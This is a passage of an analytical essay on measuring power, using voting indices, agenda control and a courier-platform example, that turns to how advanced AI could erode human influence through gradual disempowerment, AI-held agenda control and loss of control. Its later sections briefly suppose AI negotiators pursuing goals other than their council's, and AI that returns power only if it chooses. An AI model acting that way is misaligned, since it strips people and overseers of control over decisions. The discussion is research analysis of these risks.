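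In *Power* (2005), an expanded edition of a 1974 book, Steven Lukes argued that both sides still looked only for conflicts that people were aware of. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his view that the most effective use of power is to stop conflict from arising in the first place. One way to do this is to shape what people want. According to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013), Lukes originally held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Under that definition, a platform that persuaded couriers that no honest business could pay more would be exercising power over them, even if they welcomed the explanation. Lukes later revised the definition because people can have power that they never use, or use it to help those subject to it.

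This kind of power is hard to test for because an observer has to know what the couriers would have wanted without the platform's influence. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) reports the common criticism that Lukes's "real interests" are therefore only hypothetical desires. Mäntysalo's *Lukes and power* finds that critics concentrate on Lukes's claim that people have objective interests. Even if an observer could identify those interests, she would have to show that the platform had shaped the couriers' wants, and that they hadn't come to want the same things by themselves.

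Lukes insisted that evidence could refute such claims, and suggested looking at what people do when the power over them weakens. In India, many members of low castes who had seemed to accept their position tried to raise their status or converted to another religion when they had the chance. But the anthropologist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that subordinate people often reject their position all along but hide this from their superiors. An assessor should therefore rule out fear before concluding that someone has shaped the couriers' wants.

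| Form of power | Evidence to look for on the platform | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Winning open disputes | What each side demanded and what it got | The most important issues may never come up |
| Keeping issues off the agenda | Withdrawn motions, ignored petitions, closed accounts | Silence may mean that nobody cares |
| Shaping what people want | New demands after couriers learn how other platforms pay | Someone else may have shaped the new demands |

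### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Voting rules allow more exact measurement. Suppose the platform sets up a pay board with 100 votes and passes any motion that gets at least 51. The company has 50 votes, the couriers have 49 and an association of restaurants has one. The couriers seem to be almost the company's equals. To check, list every combination of yes votes that passes a motion, and mark the members it could not do without:

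| Who votes yes | Votes | Members it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Company and couriers | 99 | Company, couriers |
| Company and restaurants | 51 | Company, restaurants |
| All three | 100 | Company |

The couriers and the restaurants together have only 50 votes, so they can't pass anything without the company. The company is needed in all three winning combinations, and the other two members are needed in one each. Dividing these counts by their total of five gives the company 3/5 of the power and the couriers and the restaurants 1/5 each. The couriers' 49 votes therefore carry no more power than the restaurants' one vote.

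These shares are the *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to attack the voting system of the Nassau County board in New York State. The board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. A motion passed whenever, and only when, at least two of the three largest members supported it, so the member with 21 votes had no power. An older index, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, is the share of all possible joining orders in which a member turns a losing group into a winning one. For the pay board it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the couriers and the restaurants tie again.

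A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. On the pay board, the company and the couriers form one, as do the company and the restaurants. The company belongs to every decisive coalition, so nothing passes without its agreement, but it doesn't need the couriers if the restaurants agree. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses changes in such coalitions to track how much say people keep as AI systems take over decisions.

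A small change to the rules can matter more than a large number of votes. If a motion needed 52 votes instead of 51, the company and the restaurants could no longer pass one together. The company and the couriers would each have half the power, and the restaurants would have none. One extra vote would help the couriers less. If they had 50 votes and the quota stayed at 51, any two members could pass a motion, so each would have a third of the power.

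Both indices measure the power that the rules allow, without accounting for what the members want. If the restaurants depend on the company and always vote with it, the couriers' votes never change the outcome, though the index still gives them a fifth of the power. The indices also leave out who writes the motions.

### Choosing from someone else's list

*Agenda control* is the power to decide which options people can choose from. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed in advance by law.

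Suppose couriers vote on the monthly contribution to a hardship fund, and the fund's manager wants it to be as large as possible. The deciding voter wants a contribution of 5 and likes other amounts less the further they are from 5. The contribution is now 2. She would be equally unhappy with 8, because both are 3 away from 5, so the manager can propose 8 and get it. This assumes that an indifferent voter votes yes, but the manager could also propose 7.90, which she prefers to 2.

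Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and she could have voted no, but she ends up no better off than if there had been no vote. An assessor who asked only whether she felt free to choose would find nothing wrong. If anyone could propose an amendment, someone could suggest 5, which she prefers to both options.

The manager's power depends on how bad the fallback is:

| Contribution if the vote fails | Highest proposal she accepts | Distance from what she wants |
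|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will pay for a new one, even if a cheaper design would suit all of them better. They also found that most voters may be better off when an official can raise some money without asking them, because the threat of getting nothing is then weaker. For the same reason, they warned that requiring agencies to justify every government programme's budget from zero could strengthen the agencies that run popular programmes.

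The model allows for only one vote and assumes that the official knows exactly what voters want. Couriers who expected another vote next month might reject a proposal of 8 in the hope of a better one. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon, where the fallback depended on what each district had spent in 1916. Districts with a low 1916 figure should spend more if officials control the agenda, whereas the figure should make no difference to current spending if proposals compete freely. For the pay board, the equivalent evidence is who may put forward a motion, who may amend it, and what couriers earn if it fails.

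### Whose preferences policy follows

Couriers can also get what they want without influencing anything. Suppose they want a bonus for riding in the rain. If they do nothing, there is a 60% chance the platform will introduce one anyway, because it is short of riders on wet nights. If they campaign, the chance is 70%. The political theorist Brian Barry called the 60% *luck* and the extra ten points *decisiveness*, terms explained in *Power and luck* (2012). Couriers who could raise the chance from 5% to 45% would get their way less often but be four times as decisive. Barry thought people have more power the more opposition they can overcome.

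Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known attempt to separate luck from influence in national politics. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in American policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded which side major interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

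Gilens and Page found that each income group's support predicted policy when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64 for middle-income people and 0.81 for the affluent. When they put both income groups and interest groups into one model, the coefficient for the affluent was still 0.76, but the one for middle-income people fell to 0.03. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Some journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

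Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people seldom disagree. *When do the rich win* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) found that the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time, and that the affluent got their way in 53% of the disagreements. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) counted 185 questions on which the groups took opposite sides, and middle-income people got the result they wanted on 47% of them. Even when at least 80% of affluent people favoured a change, it happened only 52% of the time, compared with 47% for middle-income people.

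These figures are weak evidence of influence, though they show that middle-income Americans don't usually lose. Suppose that 30% of proposals pass, regardless of who supports them. If middle-income people oppose 60 out of 100 disputed proposals and support the other 40, they will get their way on 42 of the first group and 12 of the second, winning 54 out of 100 without any influence. Middle-income people did prefer the status quo more often when the two groups disagreed, so some of their wins probably happened this way.

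Bashir also questioned the statistical method. He simulated data in which middle-income support had a coefficient of about 0.4, just over half that of affluent support. In more than 20% of trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated the middle-income coefficient as practically zero. Gilens and Page replied that his simulated data did not match theirs and that correlation between the two groups' preferences does not violate any assumption of their method. They are right about the assumptions, but such correlation does make it harder to tell the two groups' effects apart.

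In 2015, Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. This holds even on issues where one group is much more supportive than the other, because both groups tend to rank proposals in a similar order. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that a group whose wishes match policy may still have no influence over it, so the match Enns found for the middle class could be what Barry calls luck.

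The latest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals on which support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice can hide a relationship that is really there. Statisticians call the effect *Simpson's paradox*. An invented example, with equal numbers of proposals in each row, shows how it works:

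| Who likes the proposals more | Support among poorer people | Support among the affluent | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poorer people | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poorer people | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among proposals that the affluent like more, those with more support from poorer people pass more often. The same is true among proposals that poorer people like more. But if we combine all four rows, 30% of proposals pass whether 30%, 50% or 70% of poorer people support them. Poorer people then seem to have no influence, while the share that passes still rises with support from the affluent.

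However, the same numbers would appear if politicians listened only to the affluent, because the percentage of proposals that pass is always 5 plus half the percentage of affluent people who support them. They would also appear if politicians responded only to poorer people and something else gave an advantage to the proposals that affluent people like more. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds more to one income group than to another. He finds that policy does follow the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

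In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes the political conclusion, since proposals the affluent like more are still more likely to become law. Enns replied that politicians could hardly track such differences between groups, so something else must explain the pattern. He also thinks it matters whether the public has a small influence or none, because people who believe they have none may stop taking part. That is a good reason to reject the claim of zero influence, but it doesn't show that influence is equal.

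The dispute also reveals little about the very rich, because a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns points out is roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The surveys leave out issues that never reached public debate, so they can't detect the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

### Formal power and de facto power

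Even a real majority on the pay board might not give the couriers much control. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish formal (*de jure*) power, which institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which comes from wealth, force or the ability to act together. A seat on the board is formal power, while being able to stop deliveries on a Friday night is de facto power.

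They use the distinction to explain why ruling elites gave ordinary people the vote. A crowd that might start a revolution has power only while it stays organised. Its rulers can promise to share their wealth, but people have little reason to believe they will keep the promise once the crowd goes home. The vote makes the promise credible because people can later use their votes to protect what they have won.

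In August 2016, Deliveroo riders in London went on strike over a plan to replace hourly pay with a fee for each delivery. Within about a week, the company said it would not force existing riders to accept the new terms. But the riders gained no lasting say over pay, and payment per delivery became the norm at Deliveroo in the following years. An assessor who looked only at the strike and the company's response would have overestimated the riders' control over pay.

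Formal power without de facto power can be just as fragile. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite that loses formal power may spend more on lobbying, bribery or violence to make up for it. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the right to vote, but white landowners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most of them from using it. An assessor therefore has to check whether people can use the powers that the rules give them.

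Ownership is the main source of formal power in markets. Voting power depends on the type of share as well as the number. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, although he owns around 13% of the company. He can decide any simple-majority vote by himself, so every other shareholder has a Banzhaf index of zero on those votes.

People who own nothing can still strike or boycott. A strike puts pressure on a company if the company can't replace the workers before their savings run out. Boycotts seem to work more through bad publicity than through lost sales. Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies that had made the national news and found roughly a quarter won some concession. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted more media attention and when the company's reputation was already suffering. Since he studied only boycotts that got into the news,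 the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

Customers can also restrain a company by switching to a competitor. Suppose a platform handles 100 restaurant orders at a profit of 9 each, for a total of 900, and wants to raise its fee by 1. It would then make 10 on each order, so it would need to keep 90 orders to earn as much as before. If it lost more than a tenth of its orders, its profit would fall. The restaurants that would take those orders elsewhere work much like a decisive coalition, but they don't need to meet or even know about one another. They also protect the restaurants that can't leave, provided the platform charges everyone the same fee. If it can tell who would leave, it can offer them a discount and raise the fee for the rest.

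Switching is a narrow form of control, though. Restaurants can make a fee increase unprofitable by switching platforms, but they can't use switching to tell the platform what they would like instead. An assessor should also check that the company changed its mind because of what people did. If it had planned to drop the new fee anyway, the restaurants didn't influence the decision.

### One person's share of control

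A person's chance of changing an outcome is not much use as a measure of control in a large society, because almost everyone scores close to zero, whether they live in a democracy or a dictatorship. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that people are free under a government if they share equally in controlling it. He sets three conditions for that control. Everyone must have an equal opportunity to take part. The control must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. And it must be effective enough that someone who dislikes a decision can put it down to "tough luck" rather than to another person's will working against her. Courts, the press and public protest matter as well as elections, because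 they let people contest decisions between votes.

A numerical example supports his view that individual influence is the wrong measure. If 100 couriers vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, any one of them has about an 8% chance of deciding the vote. Among 10,000 couriers, the chance is about 0.8%. Suppose the smaller group has a 10% chance of getting the platform to do what it voted for, and the larger group has an 80% chance. One courier's chance of changing what the platform does is then 0.8% in the smaller group and 0.64% in the larger one. By this measure, a courier loses influence by joining the larger group, even though that group has eight times as much control over the platform. As with Cohen's locked room, looking at people one at a time leads to the wrong conclusion about the group.

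Shared control also has weaknesses as a measure. Niko Kolodny's *Being under the Power of Others* (2019) raises much the same worry as Thomas Simpson, that people who share control are still in one another's power. Pettit can answer that none of a courier's colleagues has more power over her than she has over them, which is a real difference from being in a manager's power. This equality makes the arrangement fair, but it doesn't give her more influence over her own pay.

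Permanent minorities are a harder problem. Suppose 70 couriers ride by day and 30 ride at night, and every proposal for a night bonus loses by 70 votes to 30. Each courier has one vote, so a voting index assigns them equal power, but the night riders never get the bonus they want. After forty losses in a row, they could reasonably doubt that bad luck is the reason. A veto over night pay would help them, but it would also let 30 people block changes that 70 want.

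The "tough luck" test depends on what people believe, so it can fail in the same way as other reports of contentment. A night rider who has never imagined a bonus may accept her low pay as bad luck. A day rider who loses one fair vote may blame a conspiracy. Assessors should therefore check what people think of a decision against the record of who proposed it and who won. To measure one courier's share of control, an assessor can ask her to try to put a motion on the pay board's agenda. This will show how many colleagues she has to persuade and whether she can reach them outside the platform's app, which reveals more about her control than the number of votes she has.

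## How advanced AI changes human influence over institutions and markets

The couriers can put the most pressure on the platform by stopping deliveries on a Friday night. If the platform buys robots to deliver the food, a strike will cost it very little. The couriers will still have 49 votes on the pay board, but the platform will no longer have to worry about a strike when it outvotes them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to nearly everyone's influence over the economy, culture and the state. In their scenario, people can lose control of their institutions even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Most other scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a system that suddenly turns on people, or a person who uses one as a weapon.

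### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets now give people much of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. Governments and markets do this partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. A government that relies on taxes does better when its citizens are healthy and educated enough to earn, and a company needs customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived without it.

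Advanced AI could end institutions' dependence on people by doing their work more cheaply. People would also find it harder to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike by replaceable workers or a boycott by poor customers achieves little. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, including things that are bad for people, such as addictive products. Problems in one institution then spread to others, because a company that gets rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If this goes far enough, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

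Some of these premises are easier to accept than others. Companies do use profits to gain political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, but the premise that AI will be able to do most work is a forecast. The argument depends most on the claim that institutions treat people well because they need them. If that claim is false, people could stop working and still keep their influence. The claim is partly historical, so it can be tested against past cases.

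### How people could lose ground

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households spend 70. AI then raises output to 1,000. Households now live on dividends and benefits and spend 140. They can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. Companies would then have more to gain from building data centres for one another than from serving households. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that even food and housing become hard to afford.

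This outcome could occur even if no company wants it. A company that keeps people in charge of purchasing may lose to a rival whose AI decides faster. Companies face taxes on wages and rules on working conditions, but few comparable burdens when they use AI. Expectations about AI can also encourage automation. A courier considering three years of nursing training may decide against it if she thinks AI will do much of the job by the time she qualifies. If enough people make the same choice, the resulting shortage of nurses would give hospitals another reason to automate.

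The loss of human influence is harder to measure in culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, somewhat as species do. An idea can harm the people who hold it only so much, because a community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to fail, and the idea disappears with it. AI systems remove that limit because they can write and repeat ideas that no person believes.

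An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted its conversations online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. But Lukes argued that power is most effective when it shapes what people want, and if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, it may be hard to say who holds that power.

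States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, which gives people influence over them. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An automated army might never refuse an order. Surveillance could also let a government prevent protests. Elections might continue, but with politicians relying on AI to recommend which laws to pass and to interpret existing ones.

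A healthy institution might be able to correct the others. For instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem without solving it, because people would have lost their economic power over the government while the government gained economic power over them. That is a serious drawback, but how serious depends on whether votes can protect people whose work the state doesn't need.

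### What oil states show

Some governments already get their revenue largely from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a sign of what happens when a state needs its people less. If the comparison is sound, countries that depend on oil revenue should be less democratic than similar countries without it.

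In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences such as income. He found some evidence for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their economies create fewer of the industrial and office jobs in which people learn to organise.

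Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They gathered data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself as its dependence on oil and minerals changed. Countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent, and in some analyses they became more democratic. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, decades after becoming a major oil exporter.

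Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Many governments took control of their oil industries in that decade, and since about 1980 oil wealth has clearly made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

Their reply is convincing, because an average over two centuries can hide a change in the last few decades. It also fits the theory better than the original finding did, since oil can free a ruler from depending on his people only if he gets the money. Still, the recent period includes the fall of communism, when many countries without oil became democracies for reasons unrelated to oil.

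For AI, the reply suggests looking at who gets the profits. At present they would go mainly to private companies. A government that lived by taxing those companies would still depend on them, so it would be less independent than an oil-rich ruler. But it would depend on a few executives and investors rather than on the millions of workers who pay taxes now.

The comparison with oil states is least useful for countries that are already democratic, because most of the evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed in power. Norway already had strong parties, courts and unions when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. The oil evidence gives little reason to expect an established democracy to fail quickly. But oil states still need workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. A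 ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would have had less to fear, so AI could protect an existing dictator better than oil does.

### Counting who can decide

A slow decline in human influence would be hard to notice, because each decision to hand something over to AI may be sensible. Moon and Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, propose tracking it through decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Their three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

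Suppose a city committee of five people licenses delivery platforms, and three votes pass a motion. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of these. The city then replaces people with AI systems, one seat at a time:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
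| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can pass a motion without AI votes only if all three of them agree. Minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so their size alone doesn't show this change. If the AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, two of them can pass a motion with one human vote, and three can pass it without any.

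Moon and Boudreaux call this route *AI enfranchisement*. People can also lose influence through *human disenfranchisement*, when fewer of them take part. If the city abolishes two of the five original seats, any two of the three remaining people can pass a motion, so minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two even though no AI has a vote.

AI can also gain influence through agenda control, by choosing or arranging the options. Suppose the three people left on the committee want to help couriers but rank the possible measures differently:

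| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Minimum pay | Cap on platform fees | City-run app |
| Ben | Cap on platform fees | City-run app | Minimum pay |
| Carla | City-run app | Minimum pay | Cap on platform fees |

The members vote on two measures, then put the winner against the remaining one. If they start with minimum pay against the fee cap, minimum pay wins by two votes to one, then loses to the city-run app. If they start with the fee cap against the app, minimum pay wins in the end. If they start with minimum pay against the app, the fee cap wins. Software that only sets the order of votes can therefore determine the result, as long as members vote for what they prefer each time and don't plan ahead. People cast every vote, so counting who belongs to the voting coalitions would not reveal the software's influence.

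In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the subtlest of the three routes, because people never learn about the options AI leaves out. An assessor can check for it by showing the committee a random sample of proposals the software rejected and asking whether members would have wanted to discuss any of them.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be three AI members that always vote alike, but it could also be five people who act only when they all agree, because no smaller group could pass anything. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition leaves most people out, so an assessor has to look at who belongs to it as well as the number of coalitions.

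Using the metrics requires listing the members of a deciding body and identifying which of them are AI systems. This is easy for a committee but much harder for a market, where prices result from thousands of separate decisions. It is also hard when an official signs whatever the software drafts, because the official is formally the only decision-maker. The metrics also measure who decides, not whether people get what they want. An AI member that always voted as the city's residents wished would reduce the number of all-human coalitions as much as one that ignored their wishes.

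Boudreaux suggests practical warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. A low override rate is ambiguous, because people may accept nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right. An assessor could learn more by adding a few plainly bad recommendations to the real ones and counting how many the officials catch.

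Moon and Boudreaux want developers to test new models for their effects on human decision-making, just as developers already test for dangerous capabilities. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections and warfare. These minimums would slow disenfranchisement, but they would not affect who controls the agenda unless they also covered the people who prepare the options.

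### Setting goals and reaching them

People can hold every vote and still not get what they voted for. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. They draw on *cybernetics*, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves, and name four things that control requires. For a couriers' council, these might work or fail as follows:

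| Requirement | What the council needs | How AI could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | Agreement on what to ask for | Members' assistants give them conflicting advice, and they never agree |
| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Current pay data, a vote and a way to bargain | The pay formula changes hourly, while the council's data is a month old |
| Requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Some answer to each move the company can make | The company can adjust twenty terms at once, and the council can bargain over one |
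| Aligned goals | Negotiators who want what the council wants | The council's AI negotiator favours quick deals over good ones |

Even if all the decisive coalitions in this council consisted of people, it would still be failing, and Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would miss that. The cybernetic account also shows that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a pricing system became too erratic for either the company or the couriers to predict, both would lose control of pay and nobody would gain it. This could happen with software much less capable than advanced AI.

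Chin and colleagues distinguish control over AI from control over what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People might keep control over their food supply without directing every AI system, and they might go hungry even with perfect control over their machines. It also matters who has control and at what level. For example, the couriers might lose control over their shifts but keep control over their yearly income.

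People can meet this definition by lowering their goals, just as they can report contentment after lowering their expectations. If the couriers gave up on better pay and asked only for warmer jackets, they would usually get what they asked for. The rule that success must not be certain in advance excludes the most trivial goals, but not goals that people have lowered because better ones were out of reach. An assessor should therefore compare the council's current demands with its earlier ones and ask why it dropped any of them.

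### How experts rate the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, and the ratings covered the following five years.

Experts rated the concentration of power among the five most severe risks. Its average severity was 3.47 on a five-point scale, close to the highest score of 3.49. They gave it an 18% chance (confidence interval 12% to 25%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 11%.

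The study treated loss of human agency as a separate risk, which did not make the top five. With precautions, its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, given that all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but was the eighth most common answer when experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

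These ratings are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. A process that takes decades would score low over five years even if the theory were correct. The definition of catastrophe also combined outcomes of very different severity. It included a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, alongside a million deaths or worldwide authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts' explanations may be more useful. One expert called the concentration of power especially persistent because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

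### Resistance, ownership and loyal agents

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without anyone seriously fighting back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen the losses but, in his view, neglect those that would slow them. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and start conflicts. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also suggests that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI.

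Jedlička's objection has some historical support. In 2023, Hollywood writers struck for almost five months and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI, but the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues also explain that resistance may fail because companies have reasons to use their growing wealth against it. Jedlička is right that the decline isn't automatic, but his objection is strongest while people can still withhold something, and weaker for a society that waits until its work is no longer needed.

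Property might protect people even then. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined computer copies of human brains doing nearly all the work. He thought people who owned assets could live much as retirees do now, and the copies would be reluctant to seize their wealth because the same laws would protect the copies' own property. The position of today's pensioners partly supports his view. They do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and democratic governments are wary of cutting their pensions.

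Pensioners, however, have allies whom the economy still needs, because they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Ownership is also very uneven. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. People who invest through funds usually leave the votes to the fund's manager, so they receive income from companies without influencing them. Property and votes could preserve much human influence if ownership were widespread and people used their shareholder votes. Workers are in a better position to demand this while employers still need them.

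Other writers hope AI itself will represent people. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that learns her views and votes on legislation for her. In an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that their scenario is implausible if developers can make AI reliably follow its users' intentions at little extra cost. He worried more that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power. With an agent that reliably represented her, the courier could follow every pay board proposal and learn early that her influence was shrinking.

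AI agents that are each loyal to their owner can still harm those owners as a group. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) distinguishes direct alignment, in which AI achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it serves society's. If every courier's agent offers to accept slightly less to win the next delivery, all the couriers end up with lower pay. Loyal agents could avoid this by bargaining together, which would help people who now find it hard to organise. But they wouldn't give the couriers anything new to bargain with. Each courier would still have only one vote, and a company that could use robots instead would have little reason to fear a strike.

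### Taking decisions back

If delegation goes badly, people may be able to reverse it. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The reversal was easy because customers could complain, the company's managers were still in charge and plenty of people knew how to do the job.

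Those conditions might not last. Korinek describes a progression from AI that calculates, to AI that advises, to AI that decides within goals people set, and finally to AI that interprets or sets the goals. He thinks the economy is moving quickly from advice to delegated decisions. Boudreaux argues that at the final stage, people could regain power only if AI systems agreed to give it back. People might also have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be complicated and expensive.

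Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how the skills could disappear. In their model, good decisions require general knowledge that a community shares and particular knowledge of one's own situation. When people work something out for themselves, they also add to the general knowledge. An AI agent that gives good advice gives them less reason to make that effort, so the general knowledge shrinks. For example, a dispatcher who follows the software's routes saves time but discovers nothing about the city's streets to pass on to new colleagues.

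The MIT Stone Center explains that, in the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI can leave them worse off because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. The model also has a threshold below which a community's knowledge may not recover. This is a theoretical result from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't show how close any real profession is to such a threshold. But it gives a reason to doubt that people can always take back decisions they have handed to AI. An organisation can test whether its staff could do so by having them work without the system for a week each year and comparing the results.

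### Who influences AI development now

A small number of companies in two countries make most of the decisions about advanced AI. A United Nations expert panel reported in 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Governments elsewhere can regulate how people use these models within their borders, but have much less say over what the companies build.

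Researchers at AI companies have had considerable power because they are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the board members who had removed him were gone. The staff had de facto power even though the board had formal power. If AI systems come to do most AI research, employees could lose that power in the same way as couriers who compete with robots.

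California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Outsiders can hold a company to its published plan, but the law lets companies write the plans themselves.

The European Union has more formal power. Its AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. But lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruiting and managing workers, until December 2027, so a European courier whose employer manages her with such a system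 must wait until then for their protection.

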